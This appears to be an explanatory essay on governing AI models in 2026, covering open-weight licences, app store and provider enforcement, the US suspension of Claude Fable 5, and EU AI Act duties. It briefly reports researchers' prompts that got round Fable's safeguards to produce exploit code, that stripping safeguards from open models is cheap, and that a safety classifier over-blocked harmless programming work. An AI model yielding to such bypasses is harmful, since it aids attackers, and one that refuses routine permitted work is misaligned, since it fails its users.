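In 2024 researchers with ties to the Chinese army described a military intelligence tool they had built on an early Llama model. Meta said the use was unauthorised and against its policy, but it could do nothing further because the researchers had the weights and worked in a country where an American company was unlikely to win a lawsuit over it. In the same month Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama, so its ban on military use no longer applied to them.

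Most of the popular open-weight models have no usage policy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), by Chae, Kim and colleagues, covers the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They examined each model's licence and its *model card*, the page on which the developer describes the model.

| What they looked for | Share of the 500 models |
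|---|---|
| A model card | 99.6% |
| Some safety information | 75.2% |
| A stated licence | 85.0% |
| A permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT | 61.4% |
| A use policy | 21.2% |

The last figure depends on whether Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen is counted. The policy is on Alibaba's website, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it, so Chae and colleagues left it out. Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample, and counting the policy would raise the share to about 40%. Leaving it out seems right if the question is whether a user would know about the policy. More popular models did not have fuller documentation, which depended much more on who made the model.

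Chae and colleagues also doubt that a separate policy would hold up in court. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use the material and lists all the conditions for passing it on. A developer that grants those rights and then forbids some uses on another page contradicts its own licence. American courts have been sceptical of terms that users could read only by following a link and never had to accept. Open-source licences also rely on copyright, which normally protects human authorship, but a computer produced the weights. No court has settled whether copyright covers them.

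The paper proposes a version of Apache 2.0 rewritten for models, with the use policy attached to the licence itself. This would remove the contradiction, but violations on private computers would still be hard to find. The paper accepts this and suggests that download sites should make people acknowledge the rules, take reports of misuse and remove models that repeatedly cause harm. Meta already requires people to accept its terms before they download Llama from Hugging Face, but someone who gets a copy elsewhere never sees the acceptance form.

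### Who else can stop a model or an AI app?

In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. By July users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

An inference provider is better placed than a model-sharing site to restrict how a model is used, because it has customers' accounts and payment details and can forbid uses that the licence permits. For example, a provider that hosts an MIT-licensed DeepSeek model can forbid malware in its terms. But customers who dislike one provider's rules can switch to another, so the most lenient provider's rules matter most.

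App stores have sometimes blocked uses of AI that an app's developer was willing to allow. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, identified about a hundred apps in Apple's and Google's stores that could digitally undress people in photographs. Apple removed 28, and Google suspended some. Both companies' rules already covered such apps, but their reviewers had let them through.

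Apple and Google were more hesitant to act against a large company. The same month, users of X were making sexualised images of women and children with Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores, but the apps stayed. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and X restricted the image tool.

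App stores can be a useful backstop against small developers who openly sell a harmful feature, but they have no control over websites or over models that run on a user's own computer. Reviewers also can't easily tell how a general assistant will respond to a harmful request, because the same feature can produce an abusive picture or a birthday card.

### How Washington took Claude Fable 5 off the market

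In June 2026 the American government restricted Claude Fable 5, a commercial model used around the world. Anthropic had released it on 9 June. The company gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners for defending computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Americans could legally have kept using the models, but the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

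Amazon's researchers had found prompts that got round Fable's safeguards. The model identified some software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that when it repeated the work, less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. One of these models was Kimi K2.7, from a family that Moonshot publishes with open weights. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If it is correct, the order made Fable unavailable but left the same ability in an open-weight model that nobody could withdraw.

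Commerce may have worried less about those few flaws than about what else the technique would let people do. Fable was three days old and had the same weights as a model that could find and exploit flaws better than nearly any human expert. An official who had just learned of a hole in its safeguards could reasonably have wanted to stop access before investigating. But the letter did not explain the concern, so no one, including Anthropic, could answer it that evening.

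The legal basis was also doubtful. Export rules cover sending technology abroad and, within the United States, "releasing" it to a foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why these rules may not cover access to Fable. Someone who sends Fable a question gets back an answer and never sees the weights or the code. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that the mere possibility of access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. The government could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities by distillation. But the rules let American companies give foreigners in the United States the machine-readable form of a program, even though an expert could, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it.

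Commerce had also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, to justify a restriction on foreigners from everywhere. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties signed a letter with twelve questions about the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what evidence supported it, whether other models, including open-weight ones, could do the same things, and whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and the public, as the law seemed to require. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

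On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which credits Anthropic with "significant progress" and mentions the company's promise to work with the government on standards and releases. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, nineteen days after the order.

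Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming work more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, quick notice of serious misuse, and computing power for joint research. It has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent and fair process, and it thought this order did not meet that standard.

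*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the use of export controls to restrict access to a model unprecedented. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Two people told CNBC that by mid-July the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models. ChinaTechNews republished CNBC's report as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the administration gives approvals.

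### Why open weights escaped the American rules

The American government had been considering action against Chinese open-weight models since 2025. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, which restricts what foreign organisations can buy from American suppliers. Security officials considered an advisory to discourage companies from using the models, as Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* also describes a draft executive order that would have made American companies liable for security breaches involving Chinese models they hosted.

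Putting Moonshot on the Entity List could have made it harder for the company to buy chips, but Americans could still have downloaded Kimi. Making hosts liable would have restricted its use more, because a model the size of Kimi K3 needs a provider to run it, and few American providers would have accepted an open-ended risk. Neither measure would have stopped someone from running a small Qwen model on a laptop.

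The administration paused the plans because of their effect on the market, then revived them in July 2026 after Kimi K3 came out. The president's chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries spent weeks debating sanctions and trade bans, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which cites the New York Times. They backed off for the time being after objections from the technology industry, whose open letter that month had asked for restraint. Instead, the administration accused Moonshot of distilling Claude but defended open models in general. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) points out that this would let the administration act against Chinese companies without restricting the open-weight models that American companies use.

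In August the White House showed developers its framework for reviewing new models before release. Participation is voluntary, and the government gets up to 30 days to examine a model. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models and explicitly doesn't restrict open ones after release. The White House does not plan to publish the framework.

Exempting open-weight models seems odd, because they can't be recalled and an examination before release is the best chance to find a danger in them. The administration wants American open-weight models to compete with Chinese ones, which probably explains part of the choice. The scheme is also voluntary, so it depends on companies that want to cooperate with Washington. It "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework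 means for China* (2026). Reviews of closed models also give some warning about open ones. If the best open models are six or seven months behind in cybersecurity, officials who test a closed model today learn roughly what anyone may be able to download six or seven months later.

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls on open-weight models can still help if they apply at the right points. Giving someone a copy of the weights is much more clearly a release of technology than having a model answer their question. But export law exempts software that is already widely available, and that exemption may apply once a developer has published the weights. The government would therefore have to act before publication, or target hosts and chips afterwards.

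An unnamed senior White House official signalled in July that action on open models was still possible and spoke of "plenty of ongoing work", according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open source AI models*. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* reports that the White House preferred bans on particular Chinese models to a general ban.

### What the European Union requires

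Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required the developer of a general-purpose model to document how it built and tested the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two requirements but still need the copyright policy and the summary. The European Commission doesn't count a licence as free and open-source if it restricts companies above a certain number of users, so Apache 2.0 qualifies but Llama's licence doesn't. In this respect the Act favours licences that give developers less control over how their models are used.

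The exemption ends when a model poses *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of that number is six times the model's parameters times its training tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens comes to about 1.7 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. One that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens comes to 1.2 × 10²⁵, slightly above it. Even if the second model's developer later releases the weights, it must test the model against attack, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft before release.

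People who modify a model usually have no such duties. The Commission treats them as developers only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that means training on about 12 trillion more tokens. A hospital that adapts it with 10 million tokens of discharge letters would use about a millionth of that, so it would not take on a developer's duties. Neither would someone who strips out a model's safeguards, because that also takes very little computing.

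Other parts of the Act cover how models are used. For example, it bans social scoring regardless of which model an organisation runs or what the licence allows. Authorities can enforce this ban against a company or public agency they can inspect. In practice, they can't enforce the Act, or most other laws, against an anonymous person with a downloaded model until that person does something noticeable with the answers.

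### Too much control, or too little?

ICEBlock and Fable 5 support the fear that a few companies, or a government acting through them, will decide what everyone may do. In both cases officials got what they wanted within days, without first proving anything in public. Central control made this possible. If Fable's weights had been on thousands of computers, an order to Anthropic would have achieved very little.

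The Chinese military tool built on Llama is equally good evidence for the fear that nobody will be able to enforce any rules. So are the 5,000 models that moved from one site to another within weeks. Meta and Civitai both had clear rules, but people who wanted to break them could do so easily.

These fears mostly concern different uses. People disagree about pornography, protest apps and military work, and their laws differ from country to country. Any one company's rules on these uses will be wrong for many of its customers, so they benefit from being able to go elsewhere. Almost everyone agrees that a model should not help to make a biological weapon. An alternative supplier is dangerous in that case, because one unrestricted copy could be enough. Chae and colleagues cite a principle that fits this difference: a developer's restrictions on use are justified only when they are clear, predictable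 and proportionate, and when society largely agrees that the conduct is wrong.

By that standard, it makes sense to be strict about a short list of extreme dangers and lenient about nearly everything else. Current arrangements are closer to the reverse. A closed developer's classifiers block routine programming work as a precaution, while an open-weight model can be released without an independent test for the worst dangers unless European law requires one or its developer feels obliged to arrange one.

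Better procedures would ease the first fear without adding to the second. A government that wants to suspend a model could be required to give its reasons to a judge within days, and a company that removes an app could be required to name the rule it applied and allow an independent appeal. Neither requirement would help criminals much. Developers would also know in advance what might cause a suspension, which they can't learn from a framework that the White House keeps secret.

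The second fear is harder to deal with because the best remaining way to enforce rules on open weights, through the providers that run the models, is temporary. Today a few dozen providers run Kimi K3 for most of its users, and a government could require them to screen for the gravest misuse. But smaller models keep matching older, larger ones. When a laptop can run a model as capable as K3, its owner will no longer need a provider.
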